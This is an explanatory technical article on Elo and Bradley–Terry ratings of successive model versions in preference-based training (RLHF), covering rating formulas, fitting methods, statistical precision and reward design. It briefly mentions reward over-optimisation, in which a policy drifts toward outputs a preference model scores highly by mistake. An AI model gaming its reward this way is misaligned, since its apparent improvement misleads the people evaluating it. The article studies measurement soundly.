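# Elo ratings of successive model versions as a feedback signal in preference-based training

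## What an Elo rating of a model version measures

Preference-based training methods improve a language model using people's judgements about which of two replies is better. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use these methods where good behaviour is hard to specify but easy to recognise. For example, most people can pick the more helpful of two answers, though hardly anyone could write a formula for helpfulness. Developers save copies of the model at intervals during training, and several research groups have used Elo ratings, which come from competitive chess, to judge whether the newest copy is better than the last. Each copy receives a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often judges will prefer one copy's replies to the other's.

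### The training loop

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to deep neural networks, at first for simulated robots and Atari video games. Their system ran three processes at the same time. The policy (the model being trained to choose actions) acted in the game, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to increase its numerical reward. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and marked the better clip, declared a tie or declined to compare. A second neural network learned to predict rewards that explained the person's choices, and these predictions served as the policy's reward.

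Reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to judge all of it would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues therefore used a second network to predict the person's judgments, and needed human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

With language models, written outputs take the place of the clips. The policy now assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. It generates two outputs for the same prompt, and a judge, usually a paid contractor, picks the better one. Each such judgement is called a comparison. A preference model learns from many thousands of comparisons to score individual outputs, giving higher scores to those that people would tend to prefer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy towards outputs with high scores. The cycle can repeat with outputs from the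 improved policy, new comparisons and a retrained preference model. A version is a frozen copy of the policy from one point in this process; many papers call it a snapshot or checkpoint.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe training new preference models and policies about once a week at the AI company Anthropic. They had contractors chat with two versions at the same time and choose between the replies, then computed Elo ratings from those choices. Their paper is the fullest public record of version ratings and training rewards together, and it shows how easily a reader can confuse the two, because both are on the same underlying scale.

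### One model in two units

The scale is older than Elo's chess ratings. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a paper in *Biometrika* on the method of paired comparisons. Their model gives every item a score s, and the probability that a judge prefers item A to item B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

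Put another way, the logarithm of the odds that A wins equals s(A) − s(B).

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised his rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which introduced it in 1960. Elo himself assumed that a player's performance follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Language-model researchers use a variant with a logistic curve, which is nearly the same in practice and easier to handle. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) has the usual formula, in which R stands for a rating:

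P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

Apart from the units, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The exponential of one has base e and the exponential of the other has base 10 with a divisor of 400. Both give the same probability when s(A) − s(B) equals (ln 10 / 400) × (R(A) − R(B)), and since ln 10 is about 2.303, one unit of Bradley–Terry score comes to 400 / 2.303, or about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues give the same factor for converting preference-model scores into Elo points. A few gaps, worked out from the formula:

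| Gap in Elo points | Gap in preference-model score | Odds for the higher-rated side | Win rate of the higher-rated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 174 | 1.00 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The win rate here is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one side's output. A win rate p corresponds to an Elo gap of 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)). Contractors in the Anthropic study preferred the final model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, a gap of about 49 points. A gap this small is a real preference, but it takes many comparisons to distinguish from chance.

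Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward predictor with the Bradley–Terry formula and likened the result to Elo points in chess, since the difference in predicted reward between two clips estimates the probability that a person will choose one over the other. Four years later, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used the same mathematics to train preference models that score a language model's individual outputs, and to give each of several whole models one Elo rating from head-to-head tests. In both cases they minimised the average of log(1 + e^(score of the loser − score of the winner)) over the comparisons.

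Neither formula fixes a zero point. Adding 1,000 to every rating changes no predictions, so a version's rating of 1,200 is informative only when compared with another rating from the same pool. Researchers choose the zero for convenience. Bai and colleagues measure ratings relative to the first version of the policy, while *DiscoGen* (2026), which studies automated algorithm discovery and ranks models by Elo, starts every model at 1,000.

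Bai and colleagues give the win fraction, in their equation 2.1, as 1 / (1 + 10^(Δ/400)), where Δ is the difference in Elo score. The formula is correct only if Δ is the opponent's rating minus the version's own. A reader who subtracts the other way will compute a win rate of 9% for a version that is 400 points ahead, when the correct rate is 91%. The sign error appears only in that equation. The likelihood in their appendix, from which they estimated the ratings, has the correct sign, and so does their formula for preference-model scores. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which summarises contractors' preferences between models that write critiques, avoids the ambiguity by writing out both ratings with the opponent's first.

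The other slip concerns the base of the Elo formula. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) studied votes from Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. Their main text follows the usual convention that a 400-point gap means odds of about 10 to 1, but their conversion table lists a 73% win rate for the same gap, which is what the formula gives with base e instead of base 10. This inconsistency affects one of their headline claims. From a 50-point gap across Arena's top 50 models, they infer that the first would beat the fiftieth only 53% of the time. On the conventional scale, it would win 57% of the time, which is still a thin margin but more than twice as far from 50%.

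### Rating, score and result

"Elo score" can now refer to three different quantities, and most confusion about Elo in training comes from conflating them.

The smallest unit of evidence behind an Elo rating is one comparison, in which a judge sees a prompt and two outputs and picks one. One result is weak evidence by itself. When Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward predictor, they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the contractors on only about 63% of choices.

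A preference model scores a particular text written in reply to a particular prompt. It can score any output, including outputs that no person has read. Askell and colleagues describe what a preference model learns as an "Elo-like score". The score does use Elo units, but the term is slightly misleading because the preference model rates individual outputs, not versions of a model.

The rating of a version, by contrast, pools the results of a great many comparisons across different prompts and judges into a single number for the whole policy. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 comparisons between pairs of models that ranged from 200 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The ratings climbed in a straight line with the logarithm of model size up to 13 billion parameters, and then hardly moved. The researchers did not conclude that the two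 largest models were equally capable. They put the plateau down to the contractors, who had only simple instructions and a financial reason to finish quickly. I think the general lesson is hard to avoid

A model version's Elo rating measures how often a particular group of people, given particular prompts, preferred its outputs to those of particular opponents. Quality that they cannot perceive does not affect the rating.

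Chess ratings are based on many games between few players, and ratings of model versions are similar, with thousands of comparisons between a handful of versions. Individual outputs are each compared far less often. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that in RLHF each prompt-response pair is a separate player, so there are about as many players as games. Anthropic's first batch of helpfulness data held 44,000 comparisons, each between two replies that the model had written for that comparison. If each reply had its own Elo rating, most ratings would be based on a single game, and any reply the policy generated later would have no rating. The preference model avoids this problem because it scores replies from their text and generalises from similar cases.

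Bai and colleagues remark that win fractions, Elo scores and preference-model scores are conceptually interchangeable. This is true for any two items, but not when the average score of a version's outputs is treated as the version's rating. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose scores are 0, ln 2 (about 0.69) and ln 9 (about 2.20), and whose win rates against one another follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If one version always writes the middle output, and a rival writes the best output a third of the time and the worst output otherwise, the rival has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69. But the rival wins only 49.5% of the comparisons, because its best output beats the middle one 9 times in 11 and its worst output beats it 1 time in 3. The two measures can disagree because very high scores raise an average without limit,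 while a win rate cannot exceed 100%. The paper uses the example to show that, when the available policies are restricted, training for the highest expected score and training for the most wins are different goals.

### Which number trains the policy

In the Anthropic study, the preference model scored each reply the policy wrote. The reinforcement-learning algorithm received that score as the reward, minus a very small KL penalty (a deduction that grows as the policy moves away from its starting version). A version's Elo rating is not part of this calculation because it is the same for every reply the version writes.

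Bai and colleagues used Elo ratings for measurement. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever the preference model scores highly, including replies it scores highly by mistake, so a rising reward is weak evidence that replies are improving. They therefore had contractors compare versions from different points in training, which they describe as giving a "'true' Elo score" to compare with the preference model's scores. They deliberately kept the units separate, using Elo points for people's preferences and raw scores for the preference model and the training. The separation was useful because the two curves did not match.

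In Bai and colleagues' procedure, the preference model learns directly from individual comparisons, without an intermediate table of Elo ratings. General accounts tend to blur this. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a 2022 introduction by Nathan Lambert and colleagues, explains that users can compare texts from two models, that an Elo system can then rank "the models and outputs relative to each-other", and that the various ranking methods are "normalized into a scalar reward signal for training". Encyclopaedia-style summaries shorten this to say that Elo can score the outputs. A reader could easily conclude that developers compute a table of Elo ratings and feed it to the policy as reward.

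The introduction is more accurate about repeated training, where users keep ranking new outputs against those of the model's earlier versions. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues mention in a footnote that they added their model-comparison data to the preference model's training set. In the last phase of the project, they often deployed several versions at once, partly to monitor progress and partly in the hope of more varied data. A contractor's choice between two versions could thus count toward the Elo ratings, which informed the researchers, and also help train the preference model, which affected later rewards.

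## Collecting comparisons between versions and computing their ratings

Anthropic used choices made in ordinary conversations both to inform its researchers and to train its preference model. How a laboratory runs such conversations affects the ratings, sometimes more than the formula used to compute them does.

### From a conversation to a win count

Bai and colleagues asked contractors to chat with the model about any text-based task, such as answering a question or editing a document. After each message from the contractor, the interface displayed two replies. The contractor picked the more helpful and honest one, marked how strongly they preferred it, and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

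The two replies sometimes came from the same version and sometimes from different versions, and only comparisons between different versions can affect a rating. To test version A against version B, the researchers had each write one reply at every turn and counted each choice as a win for the version that wrote the preferred reply. This gave two win counts for each pair of versions, N(A) and N(B).

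When contractors were unsure which reply was better, Bai and colleagues discarded the comparison, both for training and for ratings. The training data excluded every comparison marked with the weakest level of preference, and all the others counted equally. Discarding unsure comparisons widens Elo gaps, because it removes the cases in which the two versions are hardest to tell apart. In *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (2026), judges who did not know which system had written which reply preferred the improved system 294 times and the baseline 119 times, and called 187 ties. Without the ties, the improved system wins 71.2% of comparisons, a gap of 157 Elo points. If each tie counts as half a win for either side, it wins 64.6%, a gap of 104 points. Because the same judgements can produce either gap, Elo gaps from two laboratories are hard to compare unless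 both treat ties the same way.

Bai and colleagues recruited contractors through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and Upwork, where clients can pay by the hour. Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers decided whom to keep based on how varied and sophisticated each worker's conversations were. They did not select for agreement with their own choices, which they measured only afterwards. They thought that people who write well and ask interesting questions also tend to judge well. The workforce changed during the project, and the researchers suspect that it got better.

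Bai and colleagues also found that a version's rating depends on how the laboratory runs it. Askell and colleagues' earlier tests had used top-p sampling, which restricts a model to its more probable next words. The RLHF-trained versions wrote better replies without it, so Bai and colleagues turned it off for all comparisons between versions. They give this as the main reason the gaps between the models without RLHF were smaller than before. Differences in speed could also have biased the comparisons, because some systems wrote several replies and showed only the one that the preference model scored highest, so the contractor had to wait for the finished text. When such a system was compared with an ordinary one, the interface held back both replies until both were complete.

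In each roughly weekly round of the last phase, the researchers gave contractors the newest policy alongside versions from other points in training and from earlier rounds. They added the new comparisons to all the old ones, then trained new preference models and policies instead of continuing to train the previous ones. A "later version" could therefore be a later point in one training run or the product of a later round. The researchers deployed several versions at once partly because reinforcement learning narrows the range of replies that any single policy gives.

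| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies (usually 16), as scored by an early preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF-trained versions, over about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

In the harmlessness column, the chosen reply is the worse one, because contractors tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply.

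The last row works out to about 4,400 comparisons a week. Six versions make 15 pairs, so even if every comparison had been between different versions, each pair would have averaged fewer than 300 a week. A few hundred comparisons per pair is a realistic number for ratings of this kind, and most of the difficulties below come from having so few.

A more recent account from Meta, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public release in July 2024, annotators chatted with each new version and its predecessor side by side and judged the two replies at every turn, much as at Anthropic. But Meta's procedure continues the conversation from one of the two replies at random, whichever the annotator prefers, so that the history does not favour either version. In Anthropic's procedure,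 the better version ends up writing more of the conversation. That could help it, because its opponent has to continue in a style that is not its own, or it could help the opponent, which gets a better conversation to build on. Meta's random choice avoids both effects, but annotators sometimes have to continue from a reply they did not prefer.

Nie and colleagues report win rates but don't convert them into ratings. Annotators preferred each new version to its predecessor in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, equivalent to a lead of 1 to 17 Elo points. Meta also compared its versions with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the win rate against it rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. After the release, week-long experiments on random groups of users became the main test.

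### Updating game by game, or fitting everything at once

Elo wanted ratings for chess players, who play a few games at a time and improve or decline over the years. In his system the winner of each game takes points from the loser. If the ratings give version A a probability P of winning, the update is

new R(A) = R(A) + K × (S − P)

where S is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. K, the K-factor, sets the step size. Chess organisers commonly use 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. With K = 32 and equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. If A is already 92 points ahead, P is 0.63, and A gains about 12 points for a win but loses about 20 for a defeat.

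The final ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose two versions start with equal ratings and each wins one comparison, with K = 32. The winner of the first comparison is the favourite in the second, so it loses slightly more points there than it gained. The version that won last finishes about 3 points ahead.

Bai and colleagues used a maximum-likelihood fit instead. It takes all the win counts together and finds the ratings under which those counts would have been most probable. For one pair, the log-likelihood is

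−N(A) × ln(1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))) − N(B) × ln(1 + e^(s(A) − s(B)))

where s is the rating divided by 174. The total is the sum of this expression over all pairs, and the fitted ratings are the ones that make the total as large as possible. At that point a simple condition holds: for each version, the number of wins that the ratings predict over all its comparisons equals the number it actually won. One can therefore do the fit by starting with equal ratings, raising every version that won more often than predicted, lowering every version that won less often, and repeating until nothing changes.

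The two methods are closely related. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single Elo update is one gradient-ascent step on the likelihood of one comparison, with K as the step size. Because K stays constant however many results come in, the ratings keep fluctuating around the best estimate instead of converging. The fit uses the whole record, so the order of comparisons doesn't matter. Given enough data and one fixed rating (for example, the first version set to zero), it also has a single best solution.

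A frozen version suits the fit well because its strength does not change. In chess, it makes sense to give recent games more weight because they are better evidence of how someone plays today. For a saved version, a comparison from the first week is as informative as one from the fifth if the judges and prompts are comparable. The policy in training does change, so each saved version should have its own entry in the table.

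*Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post from LMSYS, the research group that launched the Arena site, gives the same reasons for giving up sequential Elo: the group had the full history of every model's results, and most of the models were static. It had struggled to find a K that kept the ratings steady but let new models rise quickly, and had ended up averaging ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. The averages were stable, but the confidence intervals taken from the same orderings were too wide because they included the noise of the update rule.

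The switch forced LMSYS to be stricter about what counted as one model. It had been pooling votes for the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March version rated 1201 and the June version 1152, so the pooled rating had described neither accurately. LMSYS was cautious about the 49-point difference because OpenAI's service had switched automatically from one version to the other in late June, and the two had faced different users and partly different opponents. To check the difference, it put the March version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes that version's results were holding up. A laboratory that rates its own versions can avoid most of these differences in users and opponents by comparing old and new versions in the same weeks.

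LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code for the site's leaderboard, fits a Bradley–Terry model and gives a 95% confidence interval with each rating. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates language-model agents on the games they play against one another, fits the same model with an algorithm called minorisation–maximisation. Each entrant has a positive strength γ, which each round of the algorithm replaces with the entrant's number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent's term in that sum is the number of games the two played divided by their combined strengths. The algorithm stops when the strengths barely change or after 2,000 rounds, and 400 × log10(γ) converts each strength into Elo points.

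A fit is also easier to extend. Liu and colleagues give each judge a parameter that measures how sharply that person distinguishes better models from worse ones, and estimate it together with the ratings. A value near zero means that the judge's choices have little to do with the overall ranking, and a negative value means that they tend to run against it. This seems useful when judges agree as little as Anthropic's did. However, a 100-point gap no longer means a 64% win rate for everyone, because the predicted win rate depends on the judge. The method also needs enough comparisons per person, assumes that most judges are doing the job properly, and can't distinguish a judge with good but unusual taste from a careless one.

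### Three versions, three results

Suppose a laboratory has a starting version, v0, and two later versions, v1 and v2. It collects 400 comparisons for each pair and drops those marked unsure.

| Pair | Wins for the newer version | Observed win rate | Gap from this pair alone | Gap in the fit | Win rate in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 against v0 | 260 | 65% | 108 | 92 | 62.9% |
| v2 against v1 | 240 | 60% | 70 | 56 | 57.9% |
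| v2 against v0 | 272 | 68% | 131 | 148 | 70.1% |

The rating gains computed separately for each pair of versions are inconsistent. The gain is 108 points from v0 to v1 and 70 points from v1 to v2, which implies a gain of 178 points from v0 to v2, but the direct comparison gives only 131. No set of three ratings can match all three win rates, because the gain from v0 to v2 must equal the sum of the other two.

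With v0 fixed at zero, the fitted ratings are 92 for v1 and 148 for v2. These ratings are a compromise that matches each version's total wins but is off by about 8 wins for each pair. For example, v1 won 260 comparisons against v0 and 160 against v2, while the fitted win rates predict 252 and 168, for the same total of 420.

A misfit of 8 wins in 400 could easily be luck. The usual check is a chi-squared test, which takes the difference between the actual and predicted number of wins for each pair, squares it, and divides it by the variance n × p × (1 − p). The three results add up to about 2.2. Three win rates and two adjustable ratings leave one degree of freedom, so chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 14% of the time, and the laboratory has no good reason to reject its ratings.

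It has no proof that they are right, either. If the same percentages had come from 4,000 comparisons per pair, chi-squared would be about 22, and luck would no longer be a believable explanation. The three versions would then differ in a way that a single number per version cannot represent, even though the example contains no cycle (v2 beats both v1 and v0, and v1 beats v0). Bai and colleagues expected this kind of shortfall, in which the direct gap between distant versions is smaller than the sum of the gaps between successive versions.

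The comparison between v2 and v0 makes this check possible. Without it, the fit would return ratings of 0, 108 and 178 and match both remaining win rates perfectly, so the problem would go unnoticed. Testing each version only against its predecessor has this weakness. Meta's comparisons with GPT-4o avoid it, because two successive versions and a shared opponent also provide three pairwise results that can be checked against each other.

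### How precise a gap is

The standard error of a gap takes three short steps to derive. If the true win rate is p, the observed win rate over n independent comparisons has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The Elo gap is 174 × ln(p/(1 − p)), and its slope with respect to p is 174/(p(1 − p)), so a small error in the win rate becomes an error in the gap that is larger by that factor. Multiplying the two gives

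standard error of the gap = 174 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

With 400 comparisons, this error is about 17 points at a 50% win rate and about 40 points at 95%. It is larger at lopsided win rates because the losing version has so few wins, about 20 out of 400 at 95%, that a few more or fewer change the odds a lot. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

In the three-version example, estimating each gap from that pair's comparisons alone gives a standard error of about 18 points. Fitting all three versions together reduces this to about 15, because comparisons with the third version provide indirect evidence about the gap between the other two. The fitted gap between v2 and v1 is 56 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27 to 85, so v2 is very probably better than v1, but the improvement could be modest or substantial.

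Detecting improvements as small as Meta's takes far more data. Distinguishing a 52.5% win rate from 50% at the usual 95% confidence takes about 1,500 comparisons, and distinguishing 50.2% takes about 240,000. A single result of 50.2% is practically no evidence of progress, although every new version scoring above 50% is some evidence.

All of these figures hold only if the comparisons are independent, and comparisons within a conversation are not. One contractor makes about four choices in a row on one topic, often between replies that share the same strengths and faults. If the choices within a conversation had a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error would be about 26% larger than the formula gives. Repeated judgements by the same few people also make the comparisons less independent. One remedy is the bootstrap, which recomputes the ratings on many random resamples of the data and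 measures how much they vary. Each resample should draw whole conversations, or all of one person's judgements, rather than single comparisons.

The formula gives no finite rating when one version has won every comparison. The odds are then 400 to 0, and a larger gap always makes the results more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. The same thing happens to a group of versions if none of them has ever lost to a version outside the group. If two groups have never been compared with each other, the data give no information about the gap between them.

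Software usually hides this by adding a small number of imaginary results. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* starts every pair with a hundred-millionth of a win for each side, which prevents division by zero and barely affects ordinary records but doesn't help with an unbeaten version. For a record of 400 to 0, this gives a gap of about 4,200 points, while half a win for each side gives about 1,160. Both numbers come from the smoothing rather than the judges. It is more accurate to report a lower limit. At 95% confidence, 400 wins out of 400 support a gap of at least 850 points, and 20 out of 20 support at least 317. Learning more requires an opponent that sometimes wins.

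### The noise in sequential ratings

Sequential Elo has the same uncertainty from limited data, plus some of its own. Take two versions of exactly equal quality, each of which wins half the time, and let D be the gap between their ratings. Each result moves the two ratings by K × (S − P) in opposite directions, so D changes by twice that amount. As long as D is small, P is close to 1/2 + D/695, and the update becomes

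new D = (1 − K/347) × D ± K

with plus and minus equally likely. Every result knocks the gap K points up or down, and the factor in front of D draws it back towards zero. Writing c for K/347, the variance V stops growing when V = (1 − c)² × V + K², which gives

V = K² / (c × (2 − c)), or roughly 174 × K

| K-factor | Standard deviation of the gap | Comparisons that give a fit the same precision |
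|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 points | 173 |
| 8 | 37 points | 86 |
| 16 | 53 points | 42 |
| 32 | 76 points | 21 |

The formula does not include the number of comparisons, so after the first hundred or so results at K = 32, more data do not make the rating more precise. Even after 10,000 comparisons between two versions, the final gap would be as noisy as one fitted to 21 of them. With an error of 76 points, most of the improvements in this section would be undetectable.

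A smaller K reduces the noise in the ratings but makes them adjust more slowly. The rating gap between two closely matched versions takes about 347/K results to move 63% of the way to its true value, which is 11 results at K = 32, 87 at K = 4 and 347 at K = 1.

*Elo Uncovered* tested both effects by simulation. The researchers generated 1,000 results between two models with a fixed win probability, then reshuffled them up to 10,000 times and computed sequential ratings for each order. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, a single order was enough for a stable ranking. Nearer to 50%, the ratings crossed repeatedly, and the final ranking from a single order could be wrong, especially when K was high within the tested range of 1 to 64. Averages over 100 or more orders were stable, and the study recommends using at least 100. It also recommends a small K for closely matched models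 and a larger one when the difference is clear.

The simulations with three models show that Elo can rank models in the wrong order when K is too small. In one simulation, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time, while A and C never met. With K = 1 and 100 orders, B was rated 1343 and C 1361, although B should have been higher. With K = 16, B was rated 1341 and C 1333, close to the correct gap of 7 points. Every model started at 1400, and C's rating was probably still falling at K = 1. The simulated win rates were consistent with ranking A over B over C, so the error came from the rating procedure. *Elo Uncovered* presents the result as a failure of transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, but it is not evidence that human preferences are intransitive.

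The researchers then used human judgements on 400 prompts, without ties. Google's Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL 64% of the time, and the ratings hardly depended on K or on the order of the comparisons. Two sizes of Dolly, an open model family, split their comparisons 51% to 49%, and their ranking was unstable until the researchers averaged the ratings over 100 orders and kept K fairly small.

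Averaging over orders is good advice for anyone who has to use sequential Elo, but a stable average can still be imprecise. Reshuffling removes the noise caused by order, but not the noise caused by a limited number of judgements. If each of the 400 prompts gave one comparison, the standard error of the gap between the two Dolly models would be about 17 points. The measured gap is only 7, so reshuffling can't establish which model is better. Even in the simulations, with 1,000 results and a true win rate of 51%, the weaker model would win more than half of the comparisons about a quarter of the time.

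*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared sequential Elo with the Bradley–Terry fit, Glicko and a Markov chain method on real votes. Glicko extends Elo by tracking the uncertainty of each rating and changing well-established ratings more slowly. The Markov chain method ranks models by how often a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners visits each one. The study used about 245,000 votes on 57 models from Arena, where some models had fewer than 1,000 comparisons and others more than 30,000. It also used a smaller, more balanced dataset called SLAM, with 2,858 comparisons among 11 models and about 500 for each model.

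They looked for sets of three models in which judges mostly preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and counted how often the final ranking kept that order. The Bradley–Terry fit kept it most often, in 77% of cases on Arena and 57% on SLAM, compared with 68% and 53% for Elo. They also scored predictions of new results from 0 to 1, based on how closely the predicted number of wins matched the actual number. On SLAM, all four methods scored 0.87 or 0.88. On Arena, Elo scored highest with 0.90, followed by Glicko with 0.88, while the Bradley–Terry fit scored only 0.82.

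This last result is surprising, and Daynauth and colleagues' explanation is not entirely convincing. They argue that the fit overestimates models with lopsided records, and point to GPT-4 Turbo, with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But a maximum-likelihood fit makes each model's predicted total of wins equal its actual total on the data used for fitting, so it can overrate a model against some opponents only if it underrates that model against others. If the predictions for GPT-4 Turbo were too high overall, the cause is more likely another part of the calculation, such as the handling of ties or weights. Their warning about new models is sounder. A model with a short run of good results can get a very high rating from the fit, and a leaderboard that prints the rating without its standard error will mislead people.

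Daynauth and colleagues also dispute the advice to average over many orders. They ran Elo on SLAM twice, each time with 10,000 permutations and K = 25, and one model led another by 14 points in the first run but trailed it by 13 in the second. By the calculation above, averaging over 10,000 independent orders should leave less than one point of noise in the gap. The swing suggests that their runs didn't average the ratings, but carried them over from one permutation to the next or kept only the last set. If so, the experiment is good evidence against trusting any single order, but it does not refute *Elo Uncovered*.

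SLAM is the closer parallel for a laboratory rating its own versions, because the laboratory chooses the pairings and can compare every pair a similar number of times. Under those conditions, the fitted ranking was nearly identical to a plain ranking by win rate (a correlation of 0.98). Sequential Elo had a correlation of 0.91 with the win rates and was the most sensitive to its settings. The fit has no K to choose, and its standard errors show when two versions are too close to rank reliably.

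## Turning preferences into a reward for each output

A rating fitted to a few hundred comparisons can estimate the newest version's lead over the last to within about 30 points. Even an exact rating could not train the policy, because it applies to the version as a whole, and reinforcement learning requires a signal that distinguishes which outputs to make more probable. Researchers have rewarded each output separately by scoring it with a preference model, counting its wins against other outputs to the same prompt, or fitting it its own rating.

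### Why the rating itself cannot be the reward

Policy-gradient methods, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models, sample outputs from the policy, reward each one, and adjust the parameters so that better-rewarded outputs become more probable. On average, the adjustment follows

average over outputs y of r(y) × ∇ ln π(y)

where r(y) is the reward, π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to output y, and ∇ ln π(y) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more probable.

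Suppose every output earns the version's rating R. Since ∇ ln π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y), the average becomes

R × Σ π(y) × ∇ ln π(y) = R × Σ ∇π(y) = R × ∇ Σ π(y) = R × ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no slope.

Suppose a policy writes reply A 70% of the time and reply B 30% of the time, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A. The slope of ln π is 0.3 for A and −0.7 for B. If both replies earn 100, each A pushes the parameter up by 30 and each B pushes it down by 70. Seven As and three Bs cancel, at 210 each way. But a batch might contain eight As and two Bs, which push the parameter up by 100 overall. The policy would then write A more often only because the batch happened to contain more As. A constant reward therefore adds noise in proportion to its size, and the size of an Elo rating depends on an arbitrary zero point. If the training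 code first subtracts the batch's average reward, as many implementations do, the update in this example is zero.

The rating does depend on the parameters, since a slightly different policy would win slightly more or fewer comparisons. Finding that slope from ratings alone would mean rating a large number of altered copies of the policy, each with hundreds of comparisons. The individual results offer a shorter way. Against a fixed opponent, the policy's win rate is p = Σ π(y) × w(y), where w(y) is the probability that judges prefer y to the opponent's output. The slope of the rating is then

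174 / (p(1 − p)) × average over outputs y of w(y) × ∇ ln π(y)

This is an ordinary policy gradient with w(y) as the reward. To raise a version's rating, a laboratory should reward each output according to its own chance of winning, information that is lost when the results are combined into a single number. The reward then also depends on the choice of opponent, which a later section discusses.

### A preference-model score for each output

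Bai and colleagues took the preference model's score at the end of each reply and subtracted the small KL penalty:

total reward = score − 0.001 × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's current probability to its starting probability. It usually stayed below 100, which made the penalty less than 0.1 units of score, or about 17 Elo points. The researchers thought the penalty might be entirely unnecessary.

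Training with such a score can also use prompts written by a model. Bai and colleagues took 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and had a large language model generate another 369,000, showing it about ten good human queries at a time as examples. The policy learned about as efficiently from the generated prompts as from the human ones.

Bai and colleagues used the raw score as the reward because earlier work had done so, and wrote that there was "no good reason" for it. The score is on a log-odds scale, so equal increases in reward can mean very different changes in how often an output wins. Against a reference output with a score of 0, raising an output's score from 0 to 1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%. Raising the score from 5 to 6 adds the same reward but raises the chance only from 99.3% to 99.8%. Bai and colleagues suggested in a footnote that penalising bad behaviour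 more strongly might improve the worst outputs, but did not test any alternative.

The score is a good reward only if the gap between two outputs' scores predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. Bai and colleagues found that the gaps predicted contractors' choices very well for preference models trained on helpfulness data alone. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning people agreed with them somewhat more often than the gaps implied. Predicting people's choices also gets harder as the outputs improve. The final preference model picked the contractors' choice in 74% of held-out comparisons from the first batch of data, 70% of those between the best of several replies, and 67% of those from RLHF-trained versions. The reward is thus least reliable for the outputs of a well-trained policy, which is one source of over-optimisation.

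### What shifting or rescaling the reward does

A new preference model, a new judge or a new choice of units can move all the scores up or down, or spread them further apart. To see which of these changes matters, take one prompt and find the policy that does best under a KL penalty of strength β. Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × ln(π(y)/π0(y))

where π0 is the starting version. Define a new distribution

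π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z as the sum of π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* turns the objective into β × ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π*.

Adding a constant c to every reward for the prompt multiplies both Z and each exp(r(y)/β) by exp(c/β). These factors cancel, so the best policy stays the same. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, because the policy distributes probability only among outputs to the same prompt. The missing zero point of the Bradley–Terry model is therefore harmless here, provided that all the outputs to a prompt receive the same constant. If a judge becomes more lenient halfway through scoring them, later outputs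 receive higher rewards than equally good earlier ones.

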